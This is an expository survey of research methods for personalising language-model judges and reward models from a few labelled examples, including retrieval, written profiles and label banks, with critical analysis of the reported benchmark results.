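A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, instead use labelled examples to alter the activations while the model judges a new answer. Their method works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The 2025 preprint of the paper describes three steps:

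1. Turn each labelled example into a question, such as whether a response meets the criterion. Run the model on these questions, record the output of every attention head at the last token, and average each head's outputs over the examples.
2. Choose which heads to alter. The system starts with a probability of selecting each head, tries different selections on labelled examples, and raises the probability of selections that lead to correct judgements. The experiments used 600 rounds of this.
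3. To score a new answer, ask the model whether it meets the criterion and insert the stored averages at the selected heads. The score is the probability that the model's next token is "Yes".

The language model's weights stay the same, but the system still has to learn which heads to alter for each target. The examples don't take up space in the prompt when the model scores a new answer.

The preprint tests the method on RewardBench, a general test of whether a judge picks the better of two answers, with up to 130 labelled examples per category. It also introduces the PreferenceHack benchmark, in which GPT-4o-mini rewrote wrong answers to make them longer, more structured or more positive. The judge must still prefer the correct answer. Each version has 80 labelled examples and 920 test pairs. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL, which has 7 billion parameters, and for GPT-4o. Sparse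 Attention Vectors is an earlier method that uses attention head activations for classification.

| Method | RewardBench | Longer wrong answers | Structured wrong answers | Positive wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no examples | 72.0% | 1.4% | 41.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen, eight examples in the prompt | 74.6% | 8.7% | 47.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen, Sparse Attention Vectors | 74.5% | 73.5% | 65.8% | 93.8% |
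| Qwen, Activation Reward Model | 77.2% | 78.4% | 68.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 87.6% | 3.9% | 48.0% | 92.4% |

The gain on RewardBench is modest, and GPT-4o without examples still scores about 10 points higher. Activation Reward Models also beat fine-tuning Qwen on 130 examples, which reached 73.6%. With only 12 examples, their accuracy was 76.1%, almost the same as with 130. This is encouraging for small labelled sets, but RewardBench measures general quality, which the model can already judge fairly well. Twelve examples may be enough to draw on that ability but too few to teach the model one person's taste.

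The gain was much larger on PreferenceHack, where the model had to learn to go against its own tendency. Without examples, it almost always chose the longer, wrong answer. With 80 examples, it was right 78.4% of the time. However, all the wrong answers in that version were made longer in the same way, so a judge could do well by preferring short answers, without checking any facts. GPT-4o's 3.9% is also a poor comparison because it was given no examples. The result was weaker with a second model, LLaVA-OneVision, which scored 49.2% on the longer answers, about the same as guessing.

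Learning even a simple rule of personal taste, such as "prefer short answers", would be useful. The preprint suggests that the method works best when the criterion is narrow and a few examples can define it. The published version adds that the method still works well when some examples are noisy, which matters because people often contradict their own labels. But neither benchmark contains one person's judgements, so they don't show how well the method would learn a mixture of tastes from ten posts. The method also needs access to the model's internal activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer for their commercial models.

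## Putting retrieved examples in the prompt

Anyone who can send text to a language model can show it labelled examples, with no access to its activations. For the person who labels posts as offensive or acceptable, the procedure has three steps:

1. Find the labelled posts most similar to the new one, for example the nearest five, by comparing embeddings as in nearest-neighbour prediction.
2. Write a prompt that explains the task, lists these posts with the person's labels and ends with the new post.
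3. Read the probabilities that the model assigns to "offensive" and "acceptable" as its next token.

If the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.48 and the other label 0.12, with the rest spread over other tokens, the predicted chance of "offensive" is 0.48/0.60, or 80%. If a service doesn't return these probabilities, the system can ask several times and count the answers.

A language model can infer a reason for the neighbours' labels, whereas a nearest-neighbour vote can only copy them. In the earlier example, the person accepted a post about sacking a referee and rejected one about slapping a waiter. A model with both labelled posts in its prompt can infer that the person objects to calls for violence, and so reject a new post about slapping the referee. But the labels also fit other reasons, such as sympathy for waiters. The model chooses between reasons based on what it has learned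 about people in general, so it is more likely to be wrong about someone unusual.

Retrieval can also leave out the examples that show the real reason for a person's judgements. If the five nearest posts are all about referees and the person accepted all of them, the prompt won't include the post about the waiter. With ten short posts, it is simpler to include them all. Retrieval becomes useful when a person has labelled hundreds of posts or when the items are long conversations.

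Evidence is mixed on whether retrieved examples help. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts from their other writing. Predictions were better with five similar comments by the same user than with many or all of that user's posts, or with demographic details.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiPersona*, found no benefit from retrieved examples when predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. They used the PRISM dataset and Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. The table gives the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-120B with different numbers of retrieved examples.

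| Examples in the prompt | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 64.4% |
| One | 54.4% | 59.7% |
| Three | 56.3% | 62.0% |
| Five | 56.5% | 62.4% |

The margins of error are about 1.3 points for PRISM and 4 to 5 points for Chatbot Arena, so chance could explain most of these differences. The paper was also comparing retrieval with its own method, which trains a shared model on many users beforehand, and the researchers may have put less effort into tuning retrieval.

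### Order, common labels and the model's own view

A language model reads examples in sequence, so its answer may change if their order changes, unlike a kernel average. Five examples have 120 possible orders. A system can try a few of them and average the predictions, which requires running the model several times. For preference pairs, it should also swap the order of the two answers.

The model may also copy the most common label in the examples. If nine of the ten examples say "acceptable", then "acceptable" is a likely continuation whatever the new post contains. One way to measure this bias is to run the same prompt with an empty post at the end. Suppose the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.8 for the empty post and 0.7 for the real one. The odds are then 4 and 7/3, and dividing the second by the first gives corrected odds of 0.58, or a probability of 37%. The post's content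 therefore makes "acceptable" less likely, although the raw prediction was "acceptable".

This correction can go too far, because some people do accept nine posts in ten. For such a person, multiplying the corrected odds by 9 accounts for this and raises the probability to 84%. Whether to do so depends on how the system chose the ten posts. The share labelled "acceptable" estimates how often the person accepts posts if the sample was random, but it is misleading if the system deliberately asked about borderline posts.

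Examples may also fail to overcome the model's default view. In the PreferenceHack test, eight examples in the prompt did little to stop Qwen from choosing longer, wrong answers.

### SPICA: finding examples that a group agrees on

When the target is a group, the most similar example may be one on which its members disagree or have no strong opinion. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Spica*, take this into account when they choose examples. Their method, SPICA, starts from a scenario bank. Each scenario contains a user's prompt, five kinds of possible response, and ratings of those responses by individual members of the group. Because the bank keeps each person's ratings separate, the system can calculate two things about a scenario:

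- Stability is the variance between members' ratings of the same response, averaged over the responses and with a minus sign in front. It is 0 when everyone agrees and negative when they don't.
- Contrast is the variance between one member's ratings of the different responses, averaged over the members. It is high when people strongly prefer some responses to others.

Suppose two members rate five responses from 1 to 5.

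| First member's ratings | Second member's ratings | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | −2 | 2 |

Only the first scenario shows a clear, shared preference. SPICA combines the two measures with the distance d between the new prompt x and a stored prompt x′:

score(x, x′) = w₁ d(x, x′) + w₂ stability(x′) + w₃ contrast(x′) + c

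Linear regression sets the weights so that the score predicts how much the group's ratings of the two scenarios differ. The system then retrieves the scenarios with the lowest scores.

Chen and colleagues tested SPICA on four groups of Americans, divided by party (Democrat or Republican) and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. They took prompts about values and controversial subjects from PRISM and used 360 for the scenario bank, 150 for tuning and 75 for the final test. They generated new responses with language models because PRISM's own answers might not include what every group wanted. For the bank and the tuning set, 544 people rated how appropriate the responses were. Some scenarios may have had only two raters from a group, which is very few for estimating how much its members agree.

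The scenarios that SPICA retrieved had ratings closer to the group's ratings of the new prompt than scenarios retrieved by similarity alone did. The researchers measured this on the same 150 prompts they had used to fit the weights, so some improvement was likely.

Another 240 people compared four prompt formats. The examples either showed only the group's favourite response or contrasted it with the least favourite, and they gave either the full responses or a general instruction for producing them. With GPT-4o, contrasting full responses worked best, raising ratings by 0.10 points on the five-point scale compared with answers written without examples. Giving only an instruction for producing the favourite response raised ratings by 0.07 points. No format reliably helped Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model.

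In the final test, 120 new participants rated answers to the 75 remaining prompts. SPICA's best version with GPT-4o scored 0.053 points higher than retrieval by similarity alone. This difference is about 1% of the scale's range and is not statistically significant. The results varied between groups. The table shows how many points each method gained over GPT-4o without examples.

| Group | Similarity only | SPICA | Difference |
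|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 | +0.16 |

The paper describes the Republican groups as traditionally disadvantaged because other research had found that many language models favour liberal values. With similarity-only retrieval, Republicans liked the answers less than those written with no examples, even though the examples came from their own group's ratings. SPICA made the results more even across groups, but somewhat worse for non-religious Democrats.

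The gain of 0.16 was statistically significant for non-religious Republicans (p = 0.044) and just missed the usual threshold for religious Republicans (p = 0.051). With four groups, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 19% even if SPICA made no difference. A third of the participants rated a different set of answers, which left at most about 20 people per group. The similarity-only prompts showed just the favourite response, while SPICA's also showed contrasting examples, so some of SPICA's gain may come from those examples and not from better retrieval.

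With the four groups merged into one, similarity alone did about as well as SPICA. Stability also has no meaning for a single person who has rated each item once. If that person had rated several answers to each prompt, a system could still use contrast by favouring the prompts on which they had strong opinions.

### Scoring attributes and picking the closest match

Another way to limit the model's default view is to stop it from making the final choice. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, use a method called few-shot comparative regression. The language model scores every candidate answer on attributes such as care or authority, and a formula picks the candidate whose scores are closest to the target's profile. Suppose the target wants a care score of 1 and an authority score of 0. Answer A scores 0.8 and 0.6, and answer B scores 0.6 and 0.1. The distances from the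 target are

A: √(0.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.63

B: √(0.4² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.41

so the system picks B. For each attribute, the prompt contains a definition and five similar examples with their correct scores, chosen so that every possible score appears at least once. The model writes a short explanation before it gives its scores, and the best version averages five runs. A system can store the scores and reuse them for any number of users, but it needs a separate prompt for each attribute.

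The examples come from a shared set that other people labelled. They teach the model how to score an attribute, not what the target likes. The target's profile is a list of numbers supplied to the system.

Adams and colleagues built two benchmarks from existing datasets. The first has 336 morally subjective questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC), with chatbot answers labelled on six moral values: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A profile sets one of seven levels for each value, so there are 117,649 possible profiles. The second has 500 prompts from HelpSteer2, each with two answers rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each of these attributes has five levels, which gives 3,125 profiles. The correct choice is the answer whose human labels are closest to the profile. The table gives average accuracy on a sample of 60 profiles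 for MIC and 50 for HelpSteer2.

| Benchmark | Llama model (parameters) | Profile described in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIC | 3 billion | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| MIC | 70 billion | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 billion | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 70 billion | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The method was better in all four cases, but its accuracy on moral questions stayed below 60% even with the larger model. The retrieved examples contributed little. In a simpler version with one run per question, adding them to the scoring prompt raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.9 points. When the researchers instead described the profile in the prompt and added five questions with the right choice for that profile, the change in accuracy ranged from −2.6 to +0.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from separating the scoring from the choice.

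This separation also reduced the influence of the model's defaults. Models that chose an answer directly tended to favour high scores on every attribute, even when the prompt described someone who wanted low scores. Comparative regression was about equally accurate for people who wanted high scores and people who wanted low ones. But hardly anyone wants incorrect, incoherent answers, so accuracy averaged over such profiles mainly measures how well a system can be steered, and is weaker evidence of how well it would serve real users.

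To use this method for the person with ten labelled posts, a system would first have to work out their profile. It could score the posts on a few attributes and see which attributes correlate with the person's labels. Fitting five numbers to ten labels is much easier than fitting a thousand. But the study didn't test this step, and it would fail if the person cared about an attribute that wasn't scored.

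### Turning labels into a written profile

A language model can also summarise the labels as a description of the person and put that in the prompt. Users can read and correct a description, which they can't do with an embedding. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, build such a profile from a person's preference pairs in three steps:

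1. The model guesses which answer the person preferred in each pair and explains why, with no information about the person. The system discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this ten times with different subsets of the pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some held-back pairs.
2. The model turns the surviving explanations into a written profile.
3. With the profile in its prompt, the model explains the pairs again, and the system picks the most useful ones as examples.

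The final prompt contains the profile and the chosen examples. The model's weights don't change, but the researchers had already used other people's data to refine the instructions for writing profiles.

A right guess doesn't prove that the explanation is right, since guessing at random between two answers succeeds half the time. Checking against held-back pairs helps only if there are enough pairs. Suppose there are three, and each set of explanations has a 55% chance of getting any one of them right. With ten independent sets, there is an 84% chance that at least one gets all three right.

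Ryan and colleagues tested the method on 131 Chatbot Arena users (a median of 7 pairs per user) and 723 PRISM participants (a median of 22). They kept only pairs on which five language models strongly disagreed.

| Basis for the prediction | Arena, Llama 8B | Arena, Llama 70B | PRISM, Llama 8B | PRISM, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Profile only | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
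| Examples only | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Profile and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| Reward model fine-tuned on pooled data | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |

With the 70-billion-parameter model, all of the gain came from the examples, and the profile alone did slightly worse than no personal information. The profile seemed more useful to the smaller model, which did even better with the instructions refined on the larger one (61.6% on Chatbot Arena and 55.2% on PRISM). Margins of error on Chatbot Arena are about 4 points, so many of these differences are uncertain. Accuracy on that dataset rose by about 0.8 points with each extra preference pair.

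The pooled reward model beat every personalised prompt, although it treated all users alike. It had learned from thousands of choices on the same two platforms, which suggests that knowing what users there generally like helped more than a few examples from one person. The comparison probably exaggerates its lead, because the test pairs were selected for disagreement between language models, which makes them especially hard for a language model judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, also gained less from personal information. The personalised prompts lowered its accuracy from 68.1% to 66.4% on Chatbot Arena, though they raised it slightly on PRISM.

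PRISM participants had also written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini rated 56% of the largest model's profiles a strong match for the statement by the person they described, and 46% to 47% a strong match for a randomly chosen person's statement. Many profiles are therefore vague enough to fit almost anyone.

Sorensen and colleagues measured how much information is lost when a profile replaces a rater's past ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a profile of the rater's values from those ratings, and a smaller model, fine-tuned beforehand on other raters, predicted new ratings from the profile. The researchers defined usable information as the reduction in the smaller model's prediction error, or loss. For example, if the loss is 0.60 with no information about the rater, 0.50 with the past ratings and 0.53 with the profile, the profile keeps 0.07/0.10, or 70%, of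 the usable information. On the four large datasets, Gemini's profiles kept more than 70%.

A system may not need a new profile for each person. In the same study, assigning each rater to the best of eight existing profiles worked about as well as using individual profiles on one dataset about toxicity and one about political opinions. It worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements, where people's differences were harder to group.

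The quality of the profile depends on the model that writes it. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reproduces a profile that a Llama 3.2 model wrote of someone who rated whether pairs of questions meant the same thing. According to the profile, the annotator tends to give high scores to paraphrases and lower scores to other pairs, which would be true of anyone who followed the instructions. A profile can also attribute the wrong values to someone, because different values can lead to the same ratings, and it may reveal political or religious views that the person never chose to share.

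Profiles are least reliable for unfamiliar subjects. Zhang and colleagues found that two profile methods, including SynthesizeMe, were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate when the new conversation was unlike the person's earlier ones, while their own trained method lost only about 4 points. The drop in accuracy for profile methods weakens one of the main reasons to use a written profile, which is that a general description should apply where no similar example exists.

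### Coherence maximisation: inferring a group's labels

If a language model has already learned roughly what a group thinks, it may be able to write the labelled examples itself. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, June 2026) tests a method that needs no human labels from the target group, only the group's name, a pool of questions with possible answers, and a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions).

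The method starts with random labels for whether the group would give each answer. It then searches for labels that are easy to predict from one another, by maximising

Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other questions and labels)

where the base model supplies the probabilities. At each step, the system proposes changing a label. It keeps changes that raise the total and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, but less often as the search goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck too early. A run takes four to six hours. The resulting labels then serve as examples in the prompt of the instruction-tuned version of the model.

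With Llama 3.1 70B, these inferred labels worked about as well as real ones. On GlobalOpinionQA, where the task is to identify the most common survey answer in each of 13 countries, accuracy was 71.7% with inferred labels, 71.2% with real survey answers and 63.9% with only the country's name. On a survey of US Democrats, Republicans and Independents, the figures were 81.9%, 81.0% and 69.5%. Accuracy in choosing the chatbot answer that suited one of four communication styles was 78.7% with inferred labels and 79.2% with real ones.

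In a fourth test, the model wrote answers to political questions, and another language model scored how well they represented a group on a scale from 0 to 5. Inferred examples raised the score for Republicans from 2.80 to 3.88, but the score for Democrats only from 4.75 to 4.80. Republicans also gained most in the SPICA study. One would expect this if the model's default answers are already close to Democrats' views.

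Mahbub and colleagues argue that consistency between the examples matters more than the accuracy of each label. To test this, they changed the inferred labels at random until they were equally accurate but less consistent, and performance fell on all four datasets. For GlobalOpinionQA, the text reports a drop of roughly eight points, but the detailed results show a drop of 4.7, from 71.7% to 67.0%. A drop makes sense, since random errors hide the reason the model is supposed to infer from the examples. A person's own inconsistent labels could cause the same problem.

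The method depends on what the base model has learned about the group. It gave no significant gain over using the country's name for Nigeria and Russia, and accuracy fell for Brazil. OLMo 3 7B, one of the smallest models, did worse with inferred examples on three of the four datasets.

A few real labels can help in such cases. For Nigeria, the researchers added survey answers for the four questions whose inferred labels were least certain, then reran the search. Accuracy rose by more than thirty points, to 70%. When they chose the four questions at random, it was 42%. The test used only one random seed, so part of the gain may be luck. The gain for Indonesia was modest.

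Mahbub and colleagues leave individual users to future work. The method searches for labels that fit together according to the model's predictions, which suits a group whose views are often described in the model's training data. Individuals are harder because they may combine views that the model predicts will come from different people. If someone wants both higher taxes and much less immigration, and the model predicts that combination to be unlikely, the search may replace one of those views with the more typical answer.

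## Using the labels of earlier people who judge alike

A new user of a moderation service may label only eight posts, but the service may already hold thousands of labels from earlier users. This collection is called a label bank. It shows what people generally think of posts similar to the one being judged, and it may include labels from people who judge much as the new user does. How much a system should rely on it depends on how noisy the new user's own labels are and how much people's judgements differ.

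### How far to trust a person's own labels

Suppose the system wants to estimate what share of insults about football a new person finds offensive. Among earlier people this share averages m, and individual shares vary around m with variance t². The new person labels n such posts, with 1 for offensive and 0 for acceptable. Each label equals the person's true share plus random noise with variance s², and ȳ is the average of the n labels. A combined estimate gives weight w to the person's own average and the rest to the pooled one:

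estimate = wȳ + (1 − w)m

The person's average is wrong because of noise, which has variance s²/n after averaging. The pooled average is wrong because this person differs from others, and that difference has variance t². The two errors are independent, so the expected squared error of the estimate is

w²s²/n + (1 − w)²t²

This is smallest when its derivative is zero, which means ws²/n = (1 − w)t². Solving for w gives

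w = n / (n + s²/t²)

The ratio s²/t² is the number of personal labels that the pooled average is worth, and plays the same role as the constant c in the correction formula for nearest neighbours. Take s² = 0.25, the largest variance a yes-or-no label can have, and t² = 0.04, which means that people's shares have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The pooled average is then worth 6.25 labels, and the best weight on eight personal labels is 8/14.25, or about 0.56. If the pooled average is 50% and the person marks six of the eight posts as offensive, the estimate is 64%, not 75%. (With individual shares spread around 50% in this way, the noise variance actually averages 0.21, which would raise the weight to 0.60.)

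| Personal labels | Best weight on them | Typical error, own labels only | Typical error, pooled average only | Typical error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 50 points | 20 points | 19 points |
| 4 | 0.39 | 25 points | 20 points | 16 points |
| 8 | 0.56 | 18 points | 20 points | 13 points |
| 25 | 0.80 | 10 points | 20 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 0.94 | 5 points | 20 points | 5 points |

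A person's own labels should get less weight when people are more alike. If the standard deviation between people were 10 points instead of 20, the best weight on eight labels would be 0.24. The system has to estimate this spread from earlier people who gave several labels each, because one person's labels can't show how much people differ.

A bank can provide more than a single average if the earlier people fall into groups. Suppose the average share is 35% in one half and 65% in the other. The gap between the groups accounts for 0.0225 of the variance of 0.04, which leaves 0.0175 within each group. If the new person's group were known, using that group's average would reduce the typical error with eight labels from 13 to 11 points. In practice, the system has to infer the group from the same eight labels.

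### Twenty people and 600 pairs of interfaces

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) tested this approach on app screens that a language model designs on request. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced four versions of each of 100 mobile screens, which gave 400 screens and 600 pairs. Twenty people with some knowledge of interface design judged every pair, marking one screen as "better" or "much better" than the other.

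Two participants agreed on 62.4% of pairs on average. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. Agreement was 72% for forms, but between 54% and 57% for camera screens, media players and login pages, where personal labels have more to add.

Some of this disagreement reflects lasting differences in taste. Thirteen participants explained their choices on the 106 most divisive pairs, often citing the amount of imagery, readability versus visual polish, simplicity versus completeness, and light versus dark colours. When Peng and colleagues split the screens into random halves, a participant's balance between readability and polish in one half correlated strongly with their balance in the other (0.92). The correlation for colour was weaker (0.53). These figures describe people's explanations, which may be more consistent than their choices. Participants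 also kept 92.7% of their earlier choices, but they could see those choices, so this doesn't measure how often they would choose the same way without seeing them.

The prediction method treats a new person as a weighted mixture of earlier people:

1. Give every earlier person the same weight.
2. Show the new person a pair from the bank, chosen for its expected information gain about whom they resemble.
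3. Multiply each earlier person's weight by the probability that they would have given the same answer, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the person has judged eight pairs, which takes two to three minutes.
5. For a new pair of screens, retrieve the 100 most similar pairs in the bank and average their labels, weighted by the similarity of the pairs and by the weights of the people who gave the labels.

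Suppose the bank contains three people, who would choose screen A with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If the new person chooses A, the weights change from one third each to 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. A second choice of the same kind changes them to 0.69, 0.27 and 0.04. Suppose the three people labelled a retrieved pair +1, −1 and −2, where positive numbers favour A and 2 means "much better". With equal weights the average is −0.67, which predicts B. With the updated weights it is +0.33, which predicts A.

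Using the strength of each choice has a drawback, because people use the scale differently. The share of "much better" answers ranged from almost none for one participant to 94% for another. Someone who nearly always answers "much better" has almost twice the influence of someone who never does, even if their tastes are equally strong.

The method changes no network weights for the new person. The researchers had already trained a small extra layer on the earlier people's labels to adjust the embeddings from UIClip, an existing network that scores interface screenshots.

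### Where the accuracy came from

To test the method, Peng and colleagues treated each participant in turn as the new person and the other 19 as the bank. The test pairs contained no screens from the training pairs.

| Method | Personal labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UIClip's general score | 0 | 56.46% |
| Label bank, equal weights | 0 | 61.12% |
| Label bank, personal weights | 8 | 62.05% |
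| VBPR, which learns shared visual factors from earlier people | 8 | 59.80% |
| Fine-tuning UIClip on the person's labels | 8 | 59.03% |
| GPT-5.2 with the examples and a summary of the person's taste | 8 | 57.98% |
| GPT-5.2 with the examples only | 8 | 56.78% |

Nearest-neighbour prediction from the person's own eight labels stayed near chance.

Most of the gain came from other people's labels. The bank improved on UIClip's general score by 4.66 points before the new person had judged anything. Eight personal labels added another 0.93 points, or about one more correct prediction per person on a test of 120 pairs. Even without personal labels, the bank outperformed the strongest competitor, VBPR, with eight. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval for the bank's lead over VBPR (0.54 to 3.79 points) but none for the 0.93-point gain, so the benefit of personal labels is less certain.

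The gain could be small even if the participants had different tastes. New weights change a prediction only if the earlier people disagreed about the retrieved pairs, and averaging over 100 pairs tends to smooth out such disagreements. A bank of 19 people also may not include anyone very similar to the new person.

Participants' choices matched the majority's about 70% of the time, so a system that always predicted the majority's choice would score about 70%. (This figure is slightly high because each person's own vote counted towards the majority.) With equal weights, the bank scored 61%. Improving the shared part of the prediction, so that it better matched what most people like, could therefore add more than the personal weights did.

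### Why people still preferred the results

Twelve new users then wrote a description of their taste and judged eight pairs. For each of 20 new requests, they compared designs from four systems. Two of the systems chose from the same 16 designs, which GPT-5.2 had produced with the user's description in its prompt.

| System | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with no information about the user | 41.25% |
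| GPT-5.2 with the user's description | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.2 picks from the 16 designs, using the description | 50.9% |
| The label-bank method picks from the same 16 designs | 60.35% |

The label-bank method ranked first in 96.8% of the random resamples of participants. Its 60.35% is an average over all three rivals. Its lead over the closest rival, GPT-5.2's picks, was less consistent, with the label-bank method doing better on 12 of the 20 requests.

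Peng and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the personal labels, but the experiment can't show this because no system used the bank with equal weights. The label-bank method also had an advantage unrelated to the individual user, because it had learned from thousands of human judgements of similar screens, while the description-based picker relied only on GPT-5.2's general knowledge of design.

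The offline results suggest that this advantage matters more. Even modest accuracy is useful when picking the best of 16 designs. If scores and tastes jointly follow a bell curve, a method with 61.12% accuracy on pairs picks a design that beats a random one about 67% of the time, compared with about 68% for a method with 62.05% accuracy. By this rough calculation, equal weights would have given nearly the same result. But the calculation assumes that the method is as accurate on the new designs as on the old ones. Personal labels may matter more when choosing between several good designs, and only a test with equal weights could settle that.

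### When earlier people judged different items

All the participants in that study judged the same pairs, which rarely happens in a real service. In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 earlier users who each judged eight of about 26,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Two users chosen at random would have only about a one in 400 chance of having judged any of the same pairs, so their labels can almost never be compared directly.

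CoPL links people indirectly through a graph in which each user has a positive link to every answer they preferred and a negative link to every answer they rejected. If Ana and Ben liked the same answer, and Ben and Carla liked another, the graph connects Ana to Carla through Ben. A neural network passes information along these links and learns an embedding for every user and every answer. CoPL then fine-tunes a language model as a reward model that takes the user's embedding as input. The embedding determines which of eight small sets of additional weights the model uses.

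All this training happens before the new person arrives. CoPL then finds earlier users who liked the same answers and averages their embeddings. Each user u gets a weight proportional to exp(γ/κ), where

γ = Σ log P(u would make the new person's choice)

and the sum runs over the new person's labelled pairs. The constant κ controls how strongly the weights favour the best match. With κ = 1, these are the weights that Bayes' rule gives when all the candidates start out equal, as in the interface study. The difference is that CoPL predicts what earlier users would have chosen, so they needn't have judged the same pairs.

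Choi and colleagues tested this on 100 new simulated users from groups that cared most about different qualities, such as helpfulness or honesty. These are the results with a 2-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | Two groups, 8 personal labels | Four groups, 16 personal labels |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| CoPL | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Separate model for each group, with the person's group known | 64.7% | 61.3% |

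With four groups, CoPL did about as well as a system that knew each person's group. Giving the same weight to every earlier user who liked the same answers reached 59.9%, so finding those users alone provided most of the gain over the pooled model. Fitting an embedding to the new person's 16 labels reached 59.2% and takes more computation than averaging.

The gain from personalisation is much larger here than in the interface study, but this test is easier because everyone in a simulated group has the same priorities, which thousands of earlier users share. The main difficulty was applying those priorities to new text. For earlier users, the graph network correctly predicted 85% to 90% of missing labels on answers already in the graph, while the reward model got about 62% to 64% right on new answers. In the version presented at the 2025 EMNLP conference, Choi and colleagues test on two more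 datasets and again report better results than other personalised reward models.

Zollo and colleagues tried a simpler way to find similar people, which trains nothing beforehand and uses an existing embedding model. Their bank held 10,000 simulated users with 50 prompts each, along with each user's favourite and least favourite answers. A new user had given the same kind of feedback on five random prompts. The system worked in three steps:

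1. Represent each user by the average of the favourite answer's embedding minus the least favourite's.
2. Find the 20 earlier users whose averages are most similar to the new user's.
3. From these users' 1,000 prompts, take the three closest to the new request and put them in the language model's prompt with their favourite answers.

Using examples from earlier users with similar tastes worked slightly better than using the new user's own five examples, which were often about unrelated subjects. Part of the gain may have come from the more relevant subjects rather than the similar tastes, since the experiment didn't test on-topic examples from random users. In another test from the same study, even a user's least favourite answers, mislabelled as favourites, improved the results. The answers came from stronger models than the one writing the reply, so that model could learn from them without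 learning anything about the user.

### Similar users can also mislead

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, ICLR 2026) lets similar users influence a score but not determine it. Its reward model reads three of a person's preference pairs, writes a description of the person's taste and a set of scoring criteria, and scores the candidate answers. The model needs a lot of training beforehand. The developers start with a Llama model and train it on evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. They then use reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions and reasoning that covers the user's criteria, and finally add more of the hardest pairs.

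They also sort the descriptions of earlier users' tastes into 50 clusters, called prototypes, and adjust each prototype to help predict its members' choices. For a new person, the system finds the nearest prototype and picks the most similar users. It scores each answer m times from the person's own history and once from each of n similar users' histories, then adds the two averages:

score = average of the m personal scores + average of the n borrowed scores

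Both averages count equally, however many labels the person has given, which corresponds to a fixed w of 0.5 in the formula at the start of this section. The table gives the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version on the two datasets of real people's choices that Ryan and colleagues filtered for their study of written profiles.

| Personal scores | Borrowed scores | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
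| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |

Borrowed scores alone did much worse than a single personal score. Adding eight of them to 16 personal scores seemed to help, but 32 personal scores did about as well, so the main benefit may be that the system needs 24 evaluations instead of 32. With 16 borrowed scores, accuracy fell below that of one personal score, perhaps partly because the additional users are less similar to the person.

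This seems to contradict the interface study, where most of the improvement came from other people's labels. The results probably differ because Peng's group used the bank to learn what people generally like, while P-GenRM had already learned that during training. For P-GenRM, the borrowed histories mainly added other individuals' tastes, which are useful only if they match the new person's.

### A person unlike anyone in the bank

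A mixture always gives some earlier people the most weight, even if none of them is a good match. Suppose a bank contains two people. One would have made each of the new person's eight choices with probability 0.4, and the other with probability 0.3. Both predict the new person worse than a coin toss. But Bayes' rule makes the first person's weight (0.4/0.3)⁸, or about ten, times the second's, so the system gives 91% of the weight to someone who tends to disagree with the new person.

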